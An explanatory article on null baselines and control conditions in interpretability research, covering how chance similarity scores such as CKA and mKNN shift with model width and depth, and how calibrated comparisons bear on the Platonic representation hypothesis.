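# Null and control conditions in interpretability experiments across model sizes

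## What a null is and how model size can move it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what information a trained neural network's internal activity carries and which parts of the network cause a given behaviour. Researchers often run the same measurement on models of different sizes and report that some internal property grows, shrinks or first appears as the models get larger. To judge such a report, a reader needs to know what the measurement would return if the property were absent. That value is often well above zero, and it can differ between small and large models.

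A null, or null condition, is a version of the experiment from which researchers have removed the claimed property. The average score under it is the null baseline. A classifier that guesses between two equally common classes is right half the time, so the null baseline on such a task is 50%, and an accuracy of 50% is no evidence of the claimed property. A control condition is any comparison meant to rule out a specific alternative explanation of a result. For example, if a model reacts differently to long, angry messages than to short, calm ones, researchers can control for length by also testing long, calm messages. A null is the control for the explanation that the score would have been about the same without the claimed property.

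In a famous null from brain research, researchers in 2009 placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. Its opening demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with every weight set to a random value. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. A probe on the random BERT still classified film reviews by sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

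A positive control is a case where researchers know the property is present, which they use to check that the measurement can detect it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that failed. The measurement scored how far a direction in activation space lies inside the subspace associated with moral content, with 1 meaning wholly inside. At the token where refusal is determined in the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, directions known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. A low score for another direction at that position would therefore not indicate whether it was moral. Claims that a property first appears at a certain model size depend heavily on this check, because a small model in which the measurement fails looks the same as a small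 model without the property.

### What each null destroys

Researchers build a null by breaking one part of an experiment and leaving the rest unchanged. The part they break determines which explanation the comparison can rule out.

To test whether two models represent the same inputs similarly, the null should break the pairing of samples. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) take the activations of two models on the same inputs, one row per input, and shuffle the rows of one model. This removes the correspondence between the two sets of activations while preserving the spread and internal structure of each. The procedure assumes that the rows are interchangeable when no real relationship exists. That assumption fails if several rows come from the same document or video, and the shuffling then has to account for those groups.

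In a probing experiment, researchers can make a null by training the probe on real activations with shuffled labels. Any accuracy the probe then reaches comes from its capacity to fit arbitrary labels or from class imbalance. Nulls made by shuffling labels or pairings are called permutation nulls.

Both kinds of shuffling leave the trained weights unchanged. To remove what the network learned, researchers keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones, and rerun the analysis. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, yet no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. Randomising only some of the weights gives a finer comparison. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the same paper kept the trained word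 embeddings (the vectors that represent the input text before the first layer) and randomised everything above them. Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variance when given only the embeddings, and about 38% when given the output of the last random layer. Only variance explained beyond those figures can be attributed to the trained layers.

For claims about a particular direction in a model's activations, the usual null is a random direction. Experimenters need to specify how they draw it, because a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space can give a very different baseline from one drawn to match the spread of the model's real activations.

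The last case is measuring what a stage of further training did to a model. The null here is the distance between two reruns of the same recipe with different random seeds. Both reruns have been through the stage, so the distance between them reflects random variation between runs, not the effect of the stage. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a short round of fine-tuning moved a graph of internal features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The distance from the original model was 0.057 to 0.061, while two fine-tuned reruns differed from each other by 0.034 to 0.038, more than half as much. Attributing the whole distance from the original to the recipe would therefore overstate the recipe's effect.

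### Width, depth and the participation ratio

Model size usually means the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, but measurements of a model's internals involve more specific kinds of size, namely width and depth. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model holds a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Width is the number of dimensions in this vector, and depth is the number of layers. Larger models generally have more of both.

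Some similarity scores between unrelated models rise with width because extra dimensions allow more chance agreement. Extra layers raise the chance of a false positive when a researcher searches all of them and reports the best. If each layer independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, a search over 10 layers finds at least one 40% of the time, and a search over 80 layers finds at least one 98% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

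Width counts the dimensions a model has. How many it uses is a separate matter, and the common estimate is the participation ratio. Researchers record activations on many inputs, compute their covariance matrix and take its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, which give the variance along each of d perpendicular directions. Then

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that it runs from 1, when all the variance lies along a single direction, to d, the number of dimensions, when the variance is spread evenly. In a four-dimensional model with variances of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. With variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 100/52, or about 1.9. With 97, 1, 1 and 1, it drops to 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06, although the model still has four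 dimensions and three of them vary as much as before.

The number of effective directions in a real network is usually far below its width. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports about 98 to 107, averaged over the first five layers, for training runs of a model with 768 dimensions. Runs that failed to converge had 30 to 46, and two of them collapsed at one layer to 2.2 and 1.1. The failed runs also scored better on the paper's measure of legibility, 41% to 49% against 34% to 38%, because a collapsed representation has less variety to predict. A score can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to measure.

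A null can depend on how many dimensions the activations effectively use, which may be far fewer than the model's width. In a space of D equally used dimensions, a random direction keeps roughly √(3/D) of its length when projected onto a three-dimensional subspace. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.03. At the refusal token in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson measured a participation ratio (an estimate of the effective number of dimensions) of 14.7, which gives √(3/14.7), or about 0.45. The formula is only a rule of thumb here, but it accounts for the high baseline that spoiled the positive control at that token, which could not have been predicted from the model's nominal width.

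Comparing participation ratios across model sizes requires caution because they depend on both preprocessing and the number of inputs. In one set of activations from Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a ratio of 1.0 before rescaling every dimension to equal variance and 39 afterwards. This is a sign of a massive activation, a single dimension whose values are so large that it dominates the variance. The number of inputs matters because it limits the dimensionality that can be measured. For example, 64 samples can vary along at most 63 directions. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), the plain formula substantially underestimated the dimensionality of Llama 3's 4,096-dimensional activations on sets of 483 sentences. With a fixed number of inputs, the underestimate may well be worse for a wider model.

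### The permutation p-value

Once a researcher has a null, the simplest use of it is to ask how often it produces a score as high as the real one. Shuffle the data K times, recompute the score each time, and let b be the number of shuffled scores that reach or exceed the observed score. The p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(K + 1).

The formula follows from how the scores would rank if there were no real relationship. The observed score would then be one more draw from the same pool as the K shuffled scores, equally likely to land at any of the K + 1 ranks, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(K + 1). If none of 200 shuffled scores reaches the observed score, p = 1/201, or about 0.005. If nine do, p = 10/201, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

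The added ones keep the p-value above zero, whereas b/K would give zero in the first case. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) illustrates the problem with an example from genetics. Suppose a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has any real effect. About 30 genes will still have no shuffled score above the observed one. Under b/K, each of these genes gets a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. With the added ones, the p-values are slightly too large when the shuffles are independent draws, because a shuffle can happen to reproduce the original order.

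The formula also sets a minimum p-value, which is 1/101 for 100 random reinitialisations of a model and 1/21, or about 0.048, for 20. This minimum becomes a practical obstacle when each draw from the null requires a complete training run. Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit for their comparison of a base model with reruns. With four reruns, the p-value cannot be below 0.2, however large the measured difference.

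A small p-value is evidence that a score exceeds chance, but not much evidence that it grows with model size, since every model in a series can score above chance without the scores rising. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and found similarity above chance in all of them, mostly at p ≈ 0.002, the lowest value that 500 shuffles allow. Whether the similarity increases with size depends on how far each score is above its own null.

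### A reused null, worked through

In an invented study of two models, the raw score is 0.40 in the small model and 0.60 in the large one. The researchers estimate a null baseline of 0.20 on the small model and apply it to both, so the large model's baseline is a reused null. If they repeated the procedure on the large model, they would get a baseline of 0.45. The table compares the results of the two approaches.

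| | Small model | Large model | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.40 | 0.60 | rises by half |
| Null baseline | 0.20 | 0.45 | more than doubles |
| Score minus the reused null (0.20) | 0.20 | 0.40 | doubles |
| Score minus the model's own null | 0.20 | 0.15 | falls by a quarter |
| (Score − own null)/(1 − own null) | 0.25 | 0.27 | almost flat |

With the reused null, the property seems to double. The last two rows use a per-model null, estimated separately for each model with the procedure that produced its reported score, and the doubling disappears. These two rows also differ from each other, because one subtracts the null and the other rescales the score. Subtraction treats the null baseline and the real property as amounts that add up, so 0.15 means the same thing wherever it occurs. Rescaling accounts for the maximum score of 1, which is 0.80 above the small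 model's null but only 0.55 above the large model's. The calibrated score is the fraction of that distance the model covers. The data don't show which method is right. A researcher can therefore reject the doubling, but whether the property shrinks or holds steady depends on the scale chosen.

Dividing the excess by the standard deviation of the null scores gives a z-score, which also depends on how much the null scores vary. If their standard deviation were 0.05 in the small model and 0.02 in the large one, the z-scores would be 4 and 7.5, and the property would seem to grow again, only because the large model's null is less noisy. Gröger and colleagues tested several calibrations on simulated data with no real similarity. Subtraction and rescaling both brought the scores down to the proper baseline at every width, but z-scores were unreliable when the null distribution was skewed. For their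 main results, they rescale from the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores instead of the mean and set anything below that threshold to zero.

A reused null can also hide growth. Suppose both models score 0.50, but the null falls from 0.30 in the small model to 0.15 in the large one. If the small model's null is applied to both, the excess is 0.20 each time, so size appears to make no difference. With each model's own null, the excess rises from 0.20 to 0.35 and the rescaled score from 0.29 to 0.41. Some nulls do fall as models grow. For example, the mean correlation from canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure, has a chance level that rises until the width roughly equals the number of inputs, then falls as models get wider.

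A null reused from another model can mislead even when the two models are similar in size. Reblitz-Richardson used the same recipe to draw random directions in three models of seven to eight billion parameters and projected them onto the moral subspace. The 95th percentile of the projections was 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A projection of 0.50 would therefore exceed the 95th percentile in Llama and OLMo but fall well below it in Qwen.

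### When one null is enough

A claim about a single model needs only that model's null. For example, a researcher who reports that one network encodes the syntax of a sentence doesn't need a baseline from a larger network. Anyone who infers a trend from several such reports, however, needs a baseline for each network.

One null can also serve a whole series of models if its value is known not to depend on size. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours on which two models agree. For unrelated models with independently drawn inputs, Gröger and colleagues prove that its expected value is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01 at any width. Representational similarity analysis correlates the rank order of distances between inputs in two models, and in their simulations its chance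 level also stayed near zero at every width. The mKNN result holds for one pair of layers and a fixed k and n. With 200 inputs and the same k, the baseline is 0.05. A study that reports the best match among all pairs of layers needs a null for that maximum, because deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

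## Chance similarity between models grows with width and depth

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) supported the widely discussed claim that different networks become more alike as they grow, using similarity scores that rise as models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues then tested how much of such a rise remains when each pair of models is compared against its own null. Most of the rise disappeared for scores that compare all the inputs with one another, but almost all of it remained for scores that compare only near neighbours.

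### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" both derive from the same object, so a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text might organise their inputs in similar ways. In an example from Huh and colleagues, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the language model should roughly match the similarity between pictures of the two fruits in the vision model. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows.

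Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect more similarity in larger models. A larger model can represent more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best representation, if a single best one exists. Training on more tasks rules out more alternative representations. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose this bias is stronger in larger ones.

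In their main test across vision and language, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. They gave the images to vision models of several sizes and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. The score, mKNN, is the overlap between nearest neighbours, with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, in a roughly linear relationship. The highest scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

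### CKA and mKNN

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all pairwise relations among the inputs. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation and compute the inner product between every two inputs, which gives a table with n rows and n columns. CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of both tables. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per input, the linear version can also be written as

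CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

mKNN ignores most of this information. Suppose a photograph of a lighthouse has ten nearest neighbours in the vision model, and the captions of three of them are among the ten nearest neighbours of the lighthouse's caption in the language model. That input scores 0.3, and mKNN is the average over all inputs. The order of the ten neighbours and their exact distances make no difference.

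Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They considered it too strict because it also depends on how a model relates things that have nothing to do with each other, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also tried CKNNA, which applies CKA only to near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. The evidence was therefore mostly local from the start, although the hypothesis concerns the whole arrangement of inputs.

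### Why width raises CKA

Suppose two models are unrelated, and the features (activation dimensions) within each model are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The numerator of CKA depends on the cross-covariance matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1), which has one entry for each pair of features from the two models. The true value of every entry is zero.

A sample of n inputs doesn't give exactly zero, however. Each entry is a sum of n products that are positive about as often as negative, divided by n − 1, and its expected square works out at 1/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs, a typical entry is about 0.03 above or below zero. These errors would cancel in an average, but CKA squares them first, so they add up. Models of widths d_x and d_y have d_x × d_y entries, and the expected total is

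E‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1).

For two models of width 768, this comes to about 577, and for two of width 4,096 to about 16,400.

CKA then divides by the size of each model's own covariance matrix, which also grows with width, but more slowly. When the width d is small compared with the number of inputs n, the product of the two sizes is about d, so the null baseline is about d/n. In wider models, chance correlations among a model's own features also enlarge the denominator, by a factor of about 1 + d/n. For independent Gaussian features with equal variance in every direction, the baseline becomes approximately d/(n + d). The table applies this formula to 1,024 inputs, so its values are calculated for idealised features rather than measured on real models.

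| Width of both models | CKA expected by chance | mKNN expected by chance (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

CKA between unrelated models nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Using more inputs would lower this baseline, which drops to 0.29 at width 4,096 with 10,240 inputs.

The mKNN column stays at k/(n − 1) because the calculation doesn't involve width. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other. The top score of 0.16 in the Platonic study is about 16 times this baseline.

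Real activations use far fewer dimensions than the model has, so their CKA baselines are lower than those in the table. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average over all shuffles of the pairing as the square root of the product of the two participation ratios, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With a participation ratio of 100 in both models and 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.10. With a ratio of 15, it is about 0.015, whether the model has 768 dimensions or 4,096. Width therefore raises the baseline only to the extent that wider models also use more dimensions.

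Gröger and colleagues found that chance similarity rises with width in at least two families of vision models, DINOv2 and AugReg. Within each family, the models shared an architecture, training data and training objective but differed in width. On the same 1,024 images, the threshold for a CKA score to count as above chance rose with the combined width of the two models being compared, with a correlation of 0.88.

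The inflation also affects related models. Gröger and colleagues analyse two models that share part of their signal, so that their CKA would be, for example, 0.25 with unlimited data. If the number of inputs stays fixed and the width increases without limit, the measured CKA approaches 1. This happens because any two inputs are almost perpendicular in a space with very many independent dimensions. Each model's table of inner products then has large values on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so the two tables look alike whatever the models have learned.

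### Why depth raises the best match

Researchers usually don't know in advance which layers of two models will correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. For models with L_A and L_B layers, this takes L_A × L_B comparisons, which is 144 for two 12-layer models and 3,200 for an 80-layer model and a 40-layer one. Adding comparisons can never lower the maximum score, and if the scores vary by chance, the maximum tends to rise.

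Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on how fast this happens. Let μ be the average score of unrelated layers and σ a measure of the spread of their scores. They assume that the chance of a layer pair scoring more than t above μ is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), which holds with some σ for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum. The chance that at least one of M pairs does so is then at most M times as large. Once t reaches σ√(2 log M), the exponential has shrunk to 1/M and cancels the factor M, and beyond that point high scores quickly become unlikely. It follows that

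E[maximum] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant, for which 3 is large enough. The argument doesn't require layers to be independent, which those of a real network aren't. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Between 144 and 3,200 comparisons, it increases by only about 27%.

How much this matters depends on σ, which can be small with 1,024 inputs. Shi and colleagues put the typical fluctuation of a chance-corrected version of CKA under shuffling at about √2/n, or 0.0014. For mKNN, a variance formula from Gröger and colleagues gives about 0.001 if the overlaps of different inputs vary independently. If the fluctuations are roughly bell-shaped, searching over 3,200 pairs would add about 0.005 to the highest CKA score and 0.004 to the highest mKNN score. These are also arithmetic estimates, but they suggest that random fluctuation alone adds little at this sample size.

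For CKA, differences between layers can add much more to chance similarity. Suppose most layers of two models have a participation ratio of 50, but each model has one layer with a ratio of 200. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.05 for most layer pairs and 0.20 for the pair with the highest ratios. The maximum over all pairs will tend to come from that pair even if the models are unrelated. Deeper models have more layers that could form such a pair, and they are usually wider too, so the effects of depth and width compound.

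### Calibrating the best match

Gröger and colleagues estimate a separate null for each pair of models, and each null includes the search over layers.

1. Compute the similarity of every layer in the first model to every layer in the second, and keep the highest score. This is the observed score, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that the image of the lighthouse might now go with a caption about a football club. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
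3. Compute all the layer similarities again and keep the new maximum, whichever layers it comes from.
4. Repeat the second and third steps K times, with a new shuffle each time. Gröger and colleagues used between 200 and 500.
5. Sort the K shuffled maxima together with the observed score, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201 values.
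6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below the threshold.

Using the same shuffle for every layer in the second step preserves the relations among a model's layers. Adjacent layers of a trained network, such as layers 20 and 21, usually give similar scores, so they hardly count as two separate attempts to find a match. If each layer had its own shuffle, the scores of neighbouring layers would no longer be correlated. The null would then contain more independent attempts than the real comparison, and the threshold would tend to be too high.

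Recomputing the maximum over layer pairs in every shuffle ensures that the null includes the same advantage from searching as the observed maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest calibrated score does not correct for this advantage. A 95th percentile threshold lets through about 5% of unrelated pairs by design, so about 160 of 3,200 unrelated pairs would score above zero, and the highest of those scores still tends to rise with the number of pairs.

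The time needed to compute the null depends on the similarity score. With 200 shuffles on an older graphics card, it took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for mKNN. Both are fast because shuffling only rearranges tables that the researchers have already computed. Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining gap, requires a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle, so Gröger and colleagues applied it to only one family of vision models.

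They first tested the method on random data, where the right answer is known. To test the effect of width, they generated pairs of unrelated representations with 128 to 2,048 dimensions and 128 to 4,096 inputs, from bell-shaped and heavy-tailed distributions. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The false positive rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. When they added a shared signal as a positive control, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Calibrated CKA also closely matched an existing formula that corrects CKA for chance.

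The depth test used pairs of unrelated artificial models with 2 to 128 layers each, giving 4 to 16,384 layer pairs. The highest raw CKA across layer pairs increased with the number of layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately did not remove this increase, but calibrating the maximum did. The layers in this test were independent of one another, so comparing 128 of them is a much wider search than comparing 128 layers of a trained network.

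### Vision and language models after calibration

The main experiment repeated the Platonic study with the same kind of data and the same three families of language models. With five families of vision models, this gave 204 pairs. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Over that range, chance CKA for idealised features would rise from 0.16 to 0.89. Gröger and colleagues correlated the score on each similarity measure with the language model's capability rank, before and after calibration.

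| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | all inputs | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | all inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity (DINOv2 only) | all inputs | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | near neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | near neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
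| CKNNA, k = 10 | near neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The high raw correlation for CKA and the weak trend that Huh and colleagues found can both hold. A correlation measures how consistently a score rises with capability, so a small but steady rise can produce a high one.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in the global measures largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero. The 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models, so they are far from 204 independent observations, and 0.45 could reflect a weak real trend or none. Shi and colleagues later objected that calibrating a maximum over layers can reverse a size trend even when the representations don't change.

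The result for unbiased CKA is harder to interpret. Its formula corrects for chance, so unrelated layers average zero at any width. The width baseline therefore can't explain the drop from 0.65 to −0.01, and the remaining explanation is the search over layers. But if that search adds only about 0.005, as estimated above, removing it should make a large difference only where the scores are very low.

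Calibration could hardly have changed the trend for mKNN, because every pair of models has nearly the same null baseline, about 0.01 plus a few thousandths for the search. For example, a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.014 becomes 0.148. Subtracting almost the same amount from every score and rescaling by almost the same factor leaves the correlation with capability almost unchanged. The comparison does show that chance overlap in wide or deep models doesn't explain the rise in mKNN. A shuffled pairing can't test other explanations, such as a property of the captions that better language models happen to capture.

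The conclusions didn't depend on the exact threshold. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis for linear CKA, kernel CKA and mKNN with thresholds at the 90th and 99th percentiles and found the same pattern. It also held when they replaced the capability ranking with a continuous measure of how well each model predicts text.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

On this evidence, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. They suggest that neural networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships, so that two models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to a given input, but not necessarily on the arrangement of the whole set. This claim is narrower because agreement on all distances would guarantee agreement on neighbours without being required for it.

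They also tested how local the agreement is by increasing k from 10 to 100. As k increased, mKNN stayed well above chance, but its rise with model capability flattened among the larger models, even in the raw scores. Similarity grew most clearly among the closest neighbours.

A second analysis used CKA with a kernel that converts the distance between two inputs into a closeness value, exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ is now the kernel's bandwidth. A small bandwidth restricts the comparison to inputs very near each other. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to the maximum of 1, but the similarity of most model pairs didn't differ significantly from chance, and calibrated scores were near zero. At bandwidths of 2 and 5, similarity was significant but no longer rose with capability after calibration. Gröger and colleagues infer that vision and language models place the same inputs near each other,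 but not at the same exact distances.

The result at σ = 0.1 only weakly supports that inference. At this bandwidth, two inputs a distance of 0.5 apart have a closeness of about 0.000004, so nearly every input is close only to itself. Both models' tables then have ones on the diagonal and values near zero almost everywhere else, which explains why the raw scores are near 1 with or without shuffling. A kernel too narrow to detect shared local distances would give the same result as models whose local distances really differ. Running the measurement on two models known to share their local distances would show whether the kernel is too narrow.

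### Video, newer models and grouped inputs

To see whether the pattern extends beyond still images, Gröger and colleagues compared the same language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, on 1,024 video samples. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with capability. mKNN rose with the capability of the language model for the two largest video models, but rose little for the two smaller ones. This suggests that a weak model limits how similar a stronger model can be to it.

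Later results conflict on whether the original trend continues in newer language models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reran the Platonic study with recent models and found that alignment levels off as language models get stronger. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it keeps rising, provided the captions are clean and informative enough. The two results are compatible if short or noisy captions limit how much information about an image a language model can receive. Huh and colleagues had already found higher alignment with more detailed captions. If captions are the limit, the plateau would be weak evidence about the models themselves, and shuffling the image-caption pairs can't detect this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* also compares the scores with reference points other than chance. Separately trained vision and language models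 can be more similar than the two halves of a model trained to align images with text, but they remain far less similar than two models of the same modality.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calibrates all of its similarity measures with the method of Gröger and colleagues, including the shared shuffle and recomputed maximum, so the limits they state for the method also apply there. One of these limits is that similarity has no true scale against which to check a calibrated score. Gröger and colleagues therefore report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence, without claiming to prove that it does or doesn't occur.

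The other stated limit is the assumption that inputs are interchangeable, which fails when they come in groups. Suppose that 1,024 captioned images came from about 100 encyclopedia articles. Two models that recognised only which article an image or caption belonged to would place items from the same article together. Nearly all the neighbours would match, and mKNN would be close to 0.9, even though the models shared no finer structure. An unrestricted shuffle breaks up the articles and gives a baseline of 0.01. Shuffling only within articles keeps the groups intact and gives a baseline close to 0.9, so only agreement beyond the choice of article counts as similarity.

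## Whether calibration can remove a real size trend

When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best match over all layers, most of the size trend in CKA disappeared. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues objected that the calibration can cause this disappearance. A layer with a high chance level can set the threshold for a match that comes from a different layer. If that chance level rises fast enough with model size, the calibrated score falls even as the models become more alike. If this objection is right, we can't tell from the evidence whether global similarity grows with model size.

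### Where chance CKA comes from

The objection relies on the participation-ratio formula for chance CKA. CKA compares two centred tables of inner products, and nearly all of the chance level comes from their diagonals. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, so it is never negative, and shuffling the inputs only moves it elsewhere on the diagonal.

Let T_A and T_B be the sums of the two diagonals and n the number of inputs. After a random shuffle, each diagonal entry of model B averages T_B/n, so the diagonals contribute T_A T_B/n to the average total. Every row of a centred table sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries sum to −T_A for model A and −T_B for model B. Model B's n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries therefore average −T_B/(n(n − 1)), and multiplying this by −T_A gives their contribution, T_A T_B/(n(n − 1)). Adding the two contributions gives the exact average,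 T_A T_B/(n − 1).

CKA divides this total by the sizes of the two tables, where the size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For each table, the diagonal sum divided by the size equals the sum of the eigenvalues over the square root of the sum of their squares. That is the square root of the participation ratio, so

average CKA under random pairing = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1).

The formula holds for any activations, not only idealised ones. It uses only each model's own activations, so a researcher can predict the null baseline for every pair of layers before comparing the two models.

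### How the order of two model pairs can reverse

Suppose a researcher compares a vision model with two language models, one small and one large, on 1,001 inputs. The vision model has a single layer with a participation ratio of 100, and each language model has two layers.

| | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: participation ratio | 25 | 25 |
| Middle layer: chance CKA | 0.05 | 0.05 |
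| Middle layer: observed CKA | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Last layer: participation ratio | 100 | 400 |
| Last layer: chance CKA | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Last layer: observed CKA | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Best match, calibrated as a maximum | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Middle layer, calibrated against its own null | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Last layer, calibrated against its own null | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The best observed match comes from the middle layer in both language models. When the researcher shuffles the inputs, the maximum comes from the last layer, which has the higher chance CKA, so the threshold is about 0.10 for the small model and 0.20 for the large one. Rescaling gives (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22 and (0.35 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.19, so the large model appears less similar to the vision model than the small one does. But when each layer is compared with its own null, the middle layer is more similar to the vision model in the large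 model than in the small one, and the last layer is no less similar.

If s is the best observed score and b is the largest baseline, the calibrated score is below 1 by (1 − s)/(1 − b). Calibration reverses the order of two pairs if this shortfall is larger for the pair with the higher raw score. In the example, the shortfall is 0.78 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. A reversal requires the largest baseline to rise by more than the best score, and here the baseline rises by 0.10 and the score by 0.05. A reversal is very unlikely with mKNN because its baseline is uniform.

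The June 2026 version of the paper by Gröger and colleagues predates the objection and doesn't address it, but its case for including the search over layers in the null still holds. In the example, an unrelated model with the same participation ratios as the large one would reach 0.20 through its last layer. A researcher who tested that model's best match against the middle layer's baseline of 0.05 would report similarity where none exists. The threshold of 0.20 is therefore correct for deciding whether the two models share anything at all.

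The objection applies when the same threshold is also used to measure how similar two models are and to compare that similarity across sizes. A threshold can keep the false positive rate at 5% for every pair of models and still be a poor zero point for measuring how similarity grows with size.

A reversal isn't always a mistake, either. If a single layer's raw score rose by 0.05 while its baseline rose by 0.10, its similarity above chance would really have shrunk. The objection therefore needs evidence that the layer setting the threshold and the layer supplying the match behave differently in real models.

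### Trends in four families of language models

Shi and colleagues compared 17 vision models with language models from four families, using the 1,024 captioned images of the original Platonic study. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the CKA score and the size of the language model, then averaged the correlations over the vision models. For three of the four families, they recorded predictions before computing any score for the new models in those families.

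| Family | Parameters | Status of the analysis | Trend before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | explained afterwards | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | forecast, no confirmatory test | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | forecast, no confirmatory test | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | forecast, with a confirmatory test | 0.93 | 0.89 |

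In all four families, the calibration threshold stayed close to the largest baseline that the formula gives. Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where this baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters while the threshold rose by 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration.

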